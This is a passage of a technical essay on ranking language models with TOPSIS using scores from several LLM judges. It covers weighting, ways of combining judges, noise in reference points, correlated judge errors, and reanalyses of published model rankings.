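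CRITIC splits a criterion's weight between duplicate columns. This would preserve the criterion's influence in a weighted average, but in TOPSIS the square-root rule reduces it. For A, B and C, CRITIC gives accuracy a weight of 0.464 and clarity 0.536. With vector normalisation, A ranks first by 0.619 to 0.614. If the evaluator includes accuracy twice, each copy gets 0.232 and clarity keeps 0.536. The two copies then have a combined influence of only 0.328, and B overtakes A, the more accurate model, to rank first by 0.668 to 0.534.

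With CRITIC weights, a model that dominates another still ranks above it as long as every weight is positive, because the distance still has one term per column. But CRITIC calculates the weights from the score table, so adding a model can change them as well as the divisors and reference points. The new weights can also reverse the order of two existing models if neither dominates the other.

CRITIC also gives more weight to noise. Suppose three criteria have equal standard deviations. Two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the judges score the third at random, so that it correlates with neither. CRITIC gives the random criterion a weight of 0.45 and the other two 0.27 each. The weights also don't depend on why two criteria correlate. If safety and accuracy rise together because better models are better at both, CRITIC reduces their weights just as it would if the judges had failed to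 distinguish safety from accuracy.

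## Combining judges who disagree

To get one TOPSIS ranking from several judges, the evaluator has to combine their scores before, during or after the TOPSIS calculation. Taking a plain average of the scores combines them before the calculation. The choice of stage can change which model ranks first.

### Three ways to combine the judges

An evaluator can average the judges' scores on each criterion and run TOPSIS once on the resulting table, which has one column per criterion. Another option is to give each pair of judge and criterion its own column, so that three judges and two criteria give six columns. A third is to run TOPSIS separately for each judge and then average the closeness values or the ranks.

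Researchers studied this choice long before LLM judges existed, because committees face it too. In their 2007 extension of TOPSIS to groups, Shih and colleagues combine the members' preferences inside the procedure. They calculate reference points and distances separately for each member, average the distances over the group, and calculate closeness from the averages. In their examples, changing the normalisation or the type of mean left the best and worst options in place but reordered some of those in between. *Solutions to belief group decision making using extended TOPSISs* (Fu and Yang, 2007) presents a premodel, an intermodel and a postmodel, one for each point at which a group can combine its views.

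A small example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose two judges give A and B new scores for accuracy and clarity, and both criteria have equal weight:

| | A: accuracy, clarity | B: accuracy, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9, 5 | 6, 9 |
| Judge 2 | 8, 7 | 7.5, 7.1 |
| Average | 8.5, 6 | 6.75, 8.05 |

Judge 1 sees large differences between the models, while judge 2 hardly separates them. With vector normalisation, the results are:

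| Method | Closeness of A | Closeness of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then run TOPSIS | 0.441 | 0.559 | B |
| Separate columns for each judge | 0.420 | 0.580 | B |
| Run TOPSIS for each judge, then average closeness | 0.618 | 0.382 | A |
| Run TOPSIS for each judge, then average ranks | – | – | Tie |

On judge 1's scores alone, B leads by 0.583 to 0.417. On judge 2's, A leads by 0.820 to 0.180, although the models differ by only half a point on accuracy and a tenth of a point on clarity. With two models, each ahead on one criterion, closeness depends on the ratio of A's lead to B's, not on the size of either lead. If judge 2 had given A 7.55 and 7.09, only 0.05 above B on accuracy and 0.01 below it on clarity, A's closeness would barely change, at 0.825. TOPSIS therefore turns judge 2's small score differences into a large gap in closeness, and the average gives them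 the same weight as judge 1's large differences.

Other models in the table can weaken this effect by widening the range of judge 2's scores. If both judges give a third model 5 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, A still comes first on averaged closeness, but its lead over B falls from 0.236 to 0.001. Ranks discard the size of the gaps however many models there are.

Combining the judges' distances, as Shih and colleagues do, can favour either model. Their method allows an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean puts B first by 0.552 to 0.448, and the geometric mean puts A first by 0.643 to 0.357. A geometric mean responds to ratios, so it again ignores the fact that judge 2's leads are tiny. Separate columns belong to the same family, because the squared distance over all the columns is the sum of the judges' squared distances:

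$$D_i^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{ik}^2.$$

Squaring gives the judge with the largest gaps the most influence, which is why B does best with separate columns.

Squaring can also overturn dominance. Suppose three judges score P and Q equally on everything except accuracy, where judge 1 scores P at 5 and Q at 8, and judges 2 and 3 each score P at 7.5 and Q at 5.5. P's average accuracy is higher, at 6.67 to 6.33, so P dominates Q in the averaged table. With a separate column for each judge, Q ranks first by 0.511 to 0.489, because the square of one 3-point gap is larger than the sum of the squares of two 2-point gaps.

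Averaging closeness can fail in the opposite way. If judge 1 puts P ahead by 3 points on both criteria and the other two judges put Q ahead by 0.1 on both, Q wins with a mean closeness of 0.667 to P's 0.333, even though P has the higher mean score on both criteria. TOPSIS guarantees that a dominant model ranks higher only when the dominance is in the table being ranked. All these methods rank P above Q if every judge scores P at least as high as Q on every criterion, and at least one judge scores P higher on at least one criterion.

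### Four sources of disagreement

Whether judge 2 deserves an equal say depends on why its scores are so close together. Let $u_{ij}$ be the quality of model $i$ on criterion $j$. Judge $k$'s average score for that model can then take the form

$$x_{ijk}=a_k+b_k\,(u_{ij}+d_{ijk})+e_{ijk}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the judge's severity, with lower values for harsher judges, and $b_k$ is how far it spreads its scores for a given difference in quality. The term $d_{ijk}$ is a real disagreement about this model, which would remain however many questions the judge scored. The term $e_{ijk}$ is random noise, which shrinks as the judge scores more questions.

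If every judge scores every model, a judge's severity shifts every average by the same amount. Like relabelling the scale, this can change the ranking under vector normalisation but not under min-max or z-score normalisation. For example, if one of two judges is 2 points harsher than the other, every average is 1 point lower than if both were as lenient as the milder judge. The same 1-point shift reversed the ranking when the evaluator relabelled a 1–10 scale as 0–9.

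When each judge has its own column, vector normalisation also gives a harsh judge more influence, because the same gap between scores counts for more in a column of low scores. Missing scores cause a problem under any normalisation. If one of two judges is 2 points harsher than the other and scores model A but not model B, its harshness lowers A's average by 1 point without affecting B's.

If judges differed only in severity and scale use, averaging would combine their shifts into one shift and their stretches into one stretch. Every method above would then produce the same ranking under min-max or z-score normalisation. Scale use matters when the judges also disagree about the models, because the average multiplies each judge's opinion by $b_k$, so a judge that spreads its scores widely has more influence on the average than one that keeps them between 7 and 8.

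An evaluator could correct for this by stretching judge 2's scores around their average on each criterion until its gaps are as large overall as judge 1's. This multiplies judge 2's gaps by nearly 10, and A then ranks first by 0.590 to 0.410, even when the evaluator averages the scores before running TOPSIS. The correction makes sense if judge 2 detects a large difference but tends to give similar scores, but it exaggerates the difference if judge 2 detects almost none.

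The scores on individual questions can help to show whether a small gap is noise. If judge 2 scores A slightly higher for accuracy on most questions, the gap reflects a consistent preference. If A scores higher on about half the questions and B on the other half, the gap is probably noise.

Some of the compression happens when a judge reduces its opinion to one number. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) describe two judges that both return a 4, although one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it over 3, 4 and 5. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can use the expected score, which keeps differences that a single whole number hides. In most of their valid runs, expected scores followed human ratings more closely than the most probable scores did. They also tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and judge, and each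 scale was the best in at least one combination.

Real disagreement also brings the models' averages closer together. Suppose both judges give P 8 and Q 7 for accuracy. For clarity, judge 1 gives P 9 and Q 5, and judge 2 gives P 5 and Q 9. Both models average 7 for clarity, so that column has no effect and P gets a closeness of 1. P's closeness is 0.514 if each judge's scores have their own columns, and 0.597 if TOPSIS is run separately for each judge and the closeness values are averaged. P ranks first each time, but the closeness of 1 doesn't show that the judges ranked the models in opposite orders for clarity.

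In a larger table, averaging pulls the reference points inwards on any criterion where the judges favour different models. The highest average can never exceed the average of the judges' highest scores:

$$\max_i\frac{1}{K}\sum_k x_{ijk}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\max_i x_{ijk}.$$

When judges disagree on a criterion, averaging their scores pulls the highest scores down and the lowest scores up. This shrinks the criterion's range, so it has less influence on the ranking under vector normalisation. Min-max normalisation stretches the range back to its full size, even if the judges agree on little of the difference that remains between models.

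### Noisy reference points

Random noise pushes the reference points outwards. The ideal point takes the highest average in each column, and the model with the highest average is more likely than the others to have had errors in its favour. Even if every model's average is unbiased, the expected value of the highest one is at least as high as the best model's true score. The lowest average is biased downwards for the same reason.

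The bias is largest when the models are equally good. If each average has a normally distributed error with standard error $s$, independent of the other models' errors, the expected effects are:

| Equally good models | Ideal point too high by | Range that is pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $s$ | 1.13 $s$ |
| 5 | 1.16 $s$ | 2.33 $s$ |
| 10 | 1.54 $s$ | 3.08 $s$ |
| 50 | 2.25 $s$ | 4.50 $s$ |

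Suppose scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2 and each model answers 100 questions. The standard error of a model's mean score from one judge is then 0.2, and the means of ten equally good models will typically span about 0.6 points. Min-max normalisation would stretch that span to the full range from 0 to 1.

The reference points also move outwards as the evaluator adds models, even if the new models are no better or worse than the old ones, because each new model's average may be extreme by chance. This drift does not cancel when TOPSIS compares two models, as the earlier example with a fourth model S showed. The bias almost disappears if one model is far ahead on a criterion, because that model will set the ideal point regardless of the noise.

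Averaging the judges' scores before running TOPSIS reduces the bias in the reference points. If three judges make independent errors, each with standard error $s$, their average has standard error $s/\sqrt3$. Separate columns and separate TOPSIS runs both take their reference points from individual judges' scores, so those points shift outward about 1.7 times as far. Separate columns also inflate the squared gaps between models. If two models truly differ by $g$ in a column, the expected square of the measured gap is $g^2+2s^2$. Adding more judges' columns never cancels the extra term, because squared noise is always positive, whereas averaging $K$ independent judges first cuts it to $2s^2/K$.

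### How much judges disagree

One judge can give much higher scores than another and still agree closely with it about which models are better. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, tested agents that try to help users before being asked. In simulated scenarios lasting several days, they tested 23 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, scored the same 2,070 runs with the same prompts and were not told which model produced each run.

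| Measure | Qwen's mean | Gemini's mean | Mean absolute difference | Correlation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well-grounded work (0–1) | 0.427 | 0.597 | 0.170 | 0.918 |
| Complete and usable work (0–1) | 0.179 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.892 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.335 | 3.201 | 0.324 | 0.894 |

On the first two measures, the mean absolute difference equals the difference between the means. Gemini must therefore have scored almost every run at least as high as Qwen did, as expected if Qwen is the harsher judge on those measures. On trust, Gemini was slightly harsher on average but scored some runs higher than Qwen did. A judge's severity can therefore depend on the criterion, so one correction per judge would not be enough.

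The judges' different score levels would affect TOPSIS if each judge had a separate column and the columns were vector-normalised. Gemini gives a mean completeness score almost twice Qwen's, so a gap of the same size would count for nearly twice as much in Qwen's column.

After averaging over the runs of each combination, the judges' scores correlated at 0.993 for task capability, 0.950 for allocating work over time and 0.980 for trust. Oh and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge affects absolute scores more than relative rankings. The 0.993 correlation is partly due to both judges' totals including the same automatic check results. The models also differed widely, with task scores from 14 to 67 out of 100, so almost any competent judge would put most of them in the same order.

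*Creativity Benchmark* found much less stability: "Changing the judge often reorders models." GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared 11,012 pairs of marketing ideas from 16 models, using three different judging prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. Rank correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, prompt and task.

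The spread of the models probably explains much of the contrast. In the human comparisons of marketing ideas, the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Suppose the models' true quality has variance $\tau^2$, and each judge adds its own independent error with variance $s^2$. The correlation between two judges is then

$$r=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

It is 0.9 if the models' standard deviation is three times the judges' error, but only 0.2 if it is half the error, even with equally good judges. The two studies also measured different things, since Oh and colleagues compared judges with each other and the marketing study compared them with people. When the marketing study's three judges scored the same models on standard creativity tests, their rankings were broadly similar. On one of those tests, nearly every model got the maximum score for fluency and flexibility, so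 only originality separated them.

In a TOPSIS ranking, agreement between judges matters mainly for models of similar quality, because when one model is much better than another, every judge tends to score it higher and TOPSIS then ranks it higher. Judges whose scores correlate highly can also still differ in severity and in how much of the scale they use. These differences do not affect correlation but can change the result of vector normalisation.

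### Shared errors

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The trust scores in the agent study may be an example. The judges' ratings of trust correlated at 0.70 with task capability, but only at 0.23 with how often the agent respected the user's wishes about when to act without permission. Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to read simulated histories in which the agent always completed the task correctly. When the agent stopped respecting those wishes, the participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. Adding a similar judge to the panel would probably not have fixed this problem.

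The effective number of judges measures how much information a panel loses in this way. If $K$ judges have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

With independent errors, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $K$. With any positive correlation, it can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges the evaluator adds.

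*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were already equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

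The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People often disagree about such items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on a task where judges chose the better of two answers.

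Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, obtained a higher figure. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models by giving each model two prompts, one asking it to compare two answers directly and the other asking it to rate both before comparing them. On 1,133 pairs with a known better answer, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, and the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

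A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. Judges that choose at random make independent errors, so ten of them would count as ten independent judges. The open-weight judges were right only about 63% of the time on a subset of 400 pairs. On the same pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Choosing different providers did not help much. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

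Mixing strong and weak judges added independence, since the errors of leading and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% for the six leading judges but still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached without the other judges.

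These figures describe errors on single items, so they don't directly give the uncertainty of a model ranking. If every judge overrates every model's answer to one question by the same amount, the gaps between models stay the same. If the judges together favour different models on different questions, their errors largely average out over a long test. A shared preference for one model's style doesn't average out, and adding judges does little to reduce it. If such lasting errors also had a correlation of 0.391, the average of nine judges would have a standard error equal to 68% of one judge's, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. The reference points would also keep most of their bias.

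Treating correlated judges as independent also makes small differences look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the better answers won significantly more votes. For pairs that test whether an answer stays on topic, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation. Only the first test was significant in 28% of the samples, compared with at most 2% for mathematics. An evaluator who estimates the uncertainty of a TOPSIS rank by resampling should therefore draw whole questions and keep all the judges' scores for each question together.

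When each judge has a separate column, judges who always give the same scores have less combined influence than they would in an average, because of the square-root rule. This happens to give some protection against redundant judges, but the rule also gives extra influence to a lone judge who is wrong, as in the example where one gap of 3 points outweighed two gaps of 2.

### Modelling the judges

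TOPSIS needs only one number for each model and criterion, and it cannot account for differences in judge quality. Other methods estimate how informative each judge is, but they require more data and stronger assumptions.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from pairwise comparisons. Their model gives each AI model $i$ a quality score $s_i$ and each judge $k$ a discrimination parameter $\gamma_k$. The probability that the judge prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

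$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

A judge with a high $\gamma_k$ reliably chooses the model with the higher estimated quality, while a judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random. The method estimates the quality scores and the judges' parameters together, so an uninformative judge has little effect on the ranking. A judge's severity doesn't affect the ranking because each judge compares two answers directly.

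The method needs no correct answers, but it needs many comparisons, which must link all the models together, directly or through other models. In a test with six weaker and two stronger judges, it raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from fitting the same method to all the data, which favours the method. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, provides more independent evidence. The correlation with its human ranking rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

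An evaluator could fit this model once for each criterion and give the quality scores to TOPSIS. Xu and colleagues make each set of scores add up to zero, which has a convenient consequence: vector normalisation then divides by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so it produces the same ranking as z-scores. (Sum normalisation would divide by zero.)

The main weakness is that $\gamma_k$ measures how well a judge agrees with the estimated ranking, which may be wrong. The model assumes that the judges' errors are independent given quality and discrimination. If most judges prefer long answers, the estimated quality will partly measure length, and the judges with the strongest preference for length may look the most reliable.

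In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove such shared influences. They start from a table of scores with one row per answer and one column per judge, and calculate the inverse of its covariance matrix. The inverse shows how two judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges. They then separate these relationships into direct links between a few judges and the effects of hidden factors on many judges. One factor should be quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or style. The final score weights the judges by their connection to the quality factor.

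The data cannot show which factor is quality. CARE normally chooses the strongest one, assuming that quality causes more of the shared variation than any confounder does. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, this rule will choose length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is doubtful. On a set of peer reviews, one factor that CARE classed as a confounder had a correlation of about 0.49 with review length.

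The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 judges, many more than most evaluators use. CARE came closer to human ratings than a plain average on each of six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reported improvement, 26.8%, was over majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset. Compared with the plain average on that dataset, CARE reduced the error by about 9%. The same version of CARE was less accurate than averaging on three of six classification and preference datasets, although a second version designed for such data did better on some of them. All these tests measured errors on individual answers and did not rank models.

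Kohli's results suggest that reweighting judges has limited benefit. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or using an older statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Unlike CARE, neither method models shared causes of error, but no weighting can recover a difference that every judge has missed.

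Liu and colleagues' aggregator uses human ratings to learn how much weight to give each judge on each answer. Across ten test conditions, its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. A simpler method, which fixed the weights in advance and gave less weight to judges with large or correlated errors, reached 0.341. The difference of 0.043 between the aggregator and this simpler method had a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.085, so it is uncertain whether changing the weights from answer to answer helps.

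## What published model rankings show

No published study appears to apply TOPSIS to scores from a panel of LLM judges. Any claim about how the judges' severity, halo effects and shared errors would affect such a ranking is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from separate studies of judges.

The closest studies do not apply TOPSIS to scores from several LLM judges. *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) has two LLM judges score answers on three criteria, then averages the scores. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) applies a different multi-criteria method, the AHP, to LLM-based evaluation. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends combining several judges by median rank or majority vote.

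The published TOPSIS rankings of language models use human ratings, automatic metrics or both. They include the two health studies by Wu and colleagues and Nemati and colleagues, and two papers from 2025. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues) compares code models, and *RankLLM* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues) ranks models that classify the sentiment of tweets.

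| Study | What it ranked | Source of the scores | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 11 chatbots | Two human raters | Not stated |
| Nemati and colleagues | Five models, each with raw and cleaned text | Human validation and automatic metrics | Not stated |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 15 code models | Three automatic metrics | Not stated |
| Xue and colleagues | Six models, each with two prompts | Six metrics computed from the outputs, partly against human labels | Min-max |

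None of the four studies reports how adding or removing a model affects the ranking. A fifth study, *Designing metaverse interaction systems for the Turkish language* (Özkal and Başçiftçi, 2026), uses TOPSIS with vector normalisation to compare ways of adapting language models for characters in virtual worlds.

### Small differences, large gaps in closeness

Wu and colleagues asked 11 models 150 yes-or-no health questions in May 2025, in English and Chinese. Each model answered once with the question alone and once with a prompt telling it to act as a committee of experts. Two bilingual clinicians scored every answer separately and settled disagreements by discussion, so the TOPSIS ranking used one agreed score per answer. The four criteria had equal weights.

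These are the results for Chinese questions with the expert prompt:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Closeness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93.93 | 0.97 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Qwen | 93.24 | 0.95 | 0.84–0.98 |
| ChatGPT | 93.31 | 0.90 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Grok | 94.67 | 0.75 | 0.46–0.80 |
| Doubao | 91.31 | 0.70 | 0.39–0.76 |
| Hunyuan | 96.00 | 0.70 | 0.36–0.74 |
| Gemini | 91.32 | 0.65 | 0.25–0.70 |
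| Claude | 92.03 | 0.54 | 0.03–0.58 |
| Kimi | 89.30 | 0.40 | 0.00–0.43 |
| ERNIE | 85.88 | 0.13 | 0.00–0.32 |
| ChatGLM | 88.65 | 0.04 | 0.00–0.35 |

Accuracy runs from about 86% to 96%, a difference of 15 questions, while closeness runs from 0.04 to 0.97. ChatGLM answered 133 of the 150 questions correctly, but readers could easily mistake its closeness of 0.04 for a failing grade. Closeness is relative to the other models in the table, so it can span almost the whole range from 0 to 1 no matter how similar the models are.

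Hunyuan was the most accurate model but came sixth. The published figures show that accuracy had hardly any influence on this ranking, despite its weight of 0.25. Let $R$ be the range of the accuracy column after normalisation and weighting. ChatGLM's accuracy is 27% of the way from the lowest to the highest, so its distance to the anti-ideal point is at least $0.27R$, whatever its other scores. A closeness that rounds to 0.04 means that its distance to the ideal point is at least 21 times as long, or about $5.8R$. Accuracy contributes only $0.73R$ to that distance. The other three criteria must supply the rest, so their squared ranges add up to at least

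$$(5.81R)^2-(0.73R)^2\approx 33R^2.$$

Accuracy therefore accounts for at most about 3% of the squared distance between the anti-ideal and ideal points. The same calculation for Chinese questions without the expert prompt also gives about 3%.

This result also helps identify which normalisation was used. Accuracy would contribute exactly a quarter of the squared distance under min-max and at least 16% under z-scores, so neither can have produced these figures if TOPSIS used the accuracy scores in the paper. Vector normalisation could have, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on accuracy, but only if ChatGLM trailed the best model by more than two points out of ten, on average, on comprehensiveness, precision and understandability.

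### Lopsided intervals

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular questions in the test. Wu and colleagues drew new sets of questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking 1,000 times. Claude's closeness of 0.54 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.58, so almost all of it lies below the score. Gemini, Kimi, Hunyuan and Doubao have similar intervals, while ERNIE's and ChatGLM's extend mostly upwards.

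The most likely reason is that the anti-ideal point moves. ERNIE and ChatGLM score well below the other models, so they probably determine most of its coordinates. If a new set of questions suits them, the point moves much closer to every model in the middle of the table.

The closeness formula makes the loss larger than the corresponding gain. Suppose Claude's distances to the anti-ideal and ideal points are 0.54 and 0.46, which gives a closeness of 0.54. If the distance to the anti-ideal point shrinks by 0.50, closeness falls to $0.04/0.50=0.08$. If that distance grows by 0.50, closeness rises only to $1.04/1.50=0.69$. This explains the direction of the imbalance but not its full size, since Claude's published upper limit is 0.58.

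The lower limit is also hard to reconcile with vector normalisation. A closeness of 0.03 means that Claude scores almost the lowest on every criterion that matters. If ChatGLM trailed the best model by more than two points on the graded criteria, Claude would normally be about a point ahead of it. An average over 150 questions has a sampling error of only about 0.2 points, so new sets of questions would almost never eliminate that lead.

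A better-fitting explanation is that accuracy entered the calculation as a fraction between 0 and 1, alongside grades out of ten, with no effective rescaling. An average gap of about a third of a point on each graded criterion would then be enough to produce ChatGLM's closeness, and a gap that small could easily disappear in a new sample. This is a guess, and readers cannot check it because the article does not print the average grades. Some intervals in its text also differ from those in its table. For Chinese questions without the expert prompt, Doubao's interval is 0.72–1.00 in one place and 0.77–0.93 in the other.

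The results from the 150 questions do not establish the order of the models in the middle of the table. The top three are more secure, because their lower limits are all at least 0.79 and no other model's upper limit exceeds 0.80.

### Stable tiers

Wu and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into three tiers by closeness, and tested whether the tiers depended on the weights. They tried equal weights, a safety weighting with half the weight on accuracy, and a communication weighting, which the article describes in two different ways. Three weightings, two languages and two prompts gave 12 combinations. ChatGPT and Qwen were always in the top tier, and ERNIE and ChatGLM were always in the bottom tier. DeepSeek was in the top tier in nine combinations and in the second tier in the other three, which used English questions without the expert prompt.

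The safety weighting triples the weight of accuracy relative to each other criterion, which multiplies accuracy's contribution to the squared distance by nine relative to theirs. For Chinese questions with the expert prompt, this raises accuracy's share of the squared distance from at most 3% to at most 21%, so the other criteria still account for most of it.

The test does not check for rank reversal, because all 11 models stay in the table. Tiers can also hide reversals, since two models in the same tier can swap places without affecting the result. The tiers also depend on which models are listed, because the clustering algorithm sets the boundaries from their scores. A more relevant test would remove ERNIE and ChatGLM, which probably set most of the anti-ideal point, and check whether the other nine stay in the same order.

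The study concludes that the tiers "independently confirmed" that DeepSeek's answers were harder to understand in English. But understandability is one of the four criteria in the TOPSIS calculation, so the tiers are partly based on the same evidence.

### When TOPSIS agrees with an average

Ackerman and colleagues provide the best evidence that TOPSIS can be harmless. They used published results for 15 models on CrossCodeEval, a code-completion benchmark in four programming languages, and compared the TOPSIS ranking with the ranking by average score for each language. Three metrics measured how closely each completion matched the correct code. One compared the text, and two compared names, such as those of variables and functions. The two rankings were identical for Java, Python and TypeScript. For C#, three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, so the methods disagreed on 3 of 420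 pairs overall (105 per language).

The metrics' similarity probably explains much of this agreement. All three give higher scores to completions that resemble the correct code, so their scores are probably highly correlated. If each pair of metrics had a correlation of 0.9, one model would score higher on all three metrics in about 78% of the pairs of models, which would be enough to settle their order. TOPSIS would probably add just as little to an average of LLM judges' scores if those scores had a strong halo effect.

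Before averaging, Ackerman and colleagues standardised each metric using the mean and standard deviation of all 15 models' scores. The average and TOPSIS rankings therefore both depended on which models were included, and their agreement cannot show whether either would stay the same if the list of models changed. In a separate comparison across all four languages, standardising the metrics before averaging moved Stable Code 3B from sixth place to fourth, which was further than the switch to TOPSIS moved any model within a single language.

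The study also tried five other multi-criteria methods and found results very similar to those from TOPSIS. One of them, SPOTIS, was designed to be free of rank reversal. Since it gave nearly the same order as TOPSIS, the choice of reference points probably mattered little for these 15 models.

### Two surprising winners

Xue and colleagues tested each of six models with a direct prompt and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, which gave 12 entries. The models classified 1,000 tweets on each of three topics, ten times. The six criteria included the difference from human labels, the consistency of repeated answers, compliance with the requested format and variation in running time. The study used min-max normalisation and entropy weights, both of which depend on the 12 entries.

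The study checked its results by repeating the ranking on a public dataset, and reported similar trends. The published ranks only weakly support this. The rankings for the three topics correlate at 0.82 to 0.89 with one another, but at only 0.38, 0.58 and 0.58 with the ranking on the public dataset. GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning placed eighth, sixth and eighth on the three topics, but came first on the public dataset with a closeness of 0.998. GPT-4 Turbo with the same prompt fell from first, first and fourth on the topics to tenth on the public dataset.

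Only one other entry on the public dataset had a closeness above 0.12. One possible cause is that the study reversed two lower-is-better criteria by replacing each value with its reciprocal, which greatly magnifies differences between small values. Suppose three models have errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. Subtracting each error from 1 and then applying min-max normalisation gives 1, 0.89 and 0. Taking reciprocals instead gives 100, 50 and 10, which min-max normalisation converts to 1, 0.44 and 0. A model with an error very close to zero would push all the other models' normalised scores close to 0, and entropy weighting would then give that uneven column more weight.

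Both ERNIE entries had a closeness of 0 on the public dataset because the model failed to produce useful output. Keeping a failed model in the table can move the anti-ideal point on every criterion, so the evaluator should at least check how the other models rank without it.

Nemati and colleagues had models extract patient characteristics from descriptions of who could join a clinical trial. One of the ten metrics was human validation, the share of answers that checkers accepted as correct. Most of the others measured similarity to a reference answer or the quality of the writing. GPT-4 drafted the reference answers before people checked them, which may have favoured GPT-4.

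For white blood cell counts, TOPSIS ranked Bard with raw text first, although its human validation score was 0.05. GPT-4 with cleaned text scored 0.99. The study attributes Bard's low score to possible problems with the model or the data preparation, but it is also a problem that TOPSIS ranked such a low-scoring model first. The sample for this task was small (37 descriptions).

The weights help to explain how this could happen. Human validation had one of the highest weights, 1, but that was only 11% of the total. Precision, recall and the F1-score, which is calculated from the other two, also had weights of 1. If those three rise and fall together, the square-root rule gives them a combined influence of 1.73. Even fluency and coherence, which were among the lowest-weighted metrics at 0.85 each, could together outweigh human validation. Under min-max normalisation with two entries, a model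 that led on both would have a lead of $\sqrt{0.85^2+0.85^2}=1.20$, against its rival's lead of 1 on human validation.

In four of the six tasks, the TOPSIS winner had a lower human validation score than the best entry. The white blood cell result was an extreme case, as the difference in the other three tasks was between 0.04 and 0.07.

In *User-Defined Trade-Offs in LLM Benchmarking*, Gjorgjevikj, Nikolikj and colleagues (2025) used multi-criteria methods and found that some models kept their ranks while others moved significantly when they removed correlated datasets. This differs from a test for rank reversal, which changes the table's rows (the models) rather than its columns (the datasets).

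### Removing models from a judged table

Wu and colleagues, Ackerman and colleagues, and Xue and colleagues do not print the full score tables behind their rankings, so readers cannot use the articles to recalculate the rankings with a model left out. But Yu and colleagues print enough scores from LLM judges to try TOPSIS on them.

In the study, six models answered 520 supply-chain tasks. Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B judged each answer on numerical accuracy, reasoning and knowledge of the field, and the study averaged their scores into one quality score. It also estimated the carbon emissions from generating each answer, with an uncertainty of ±50%. The closeness values below are new calculations, not results from the paper. They give equal weight to quality and carbon per task.

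| Model | Quality | Carbon (g) | Vector, all six | Vector, without DeepSeek | Min-max, all six | Min-max, without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.723 | 0.401 | 0.978 | 0.890 | 0.984 | 0.923 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.022 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.918 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.613 | 3.427 | 0.790 | 0.063 | 0.644 | 0.286 |
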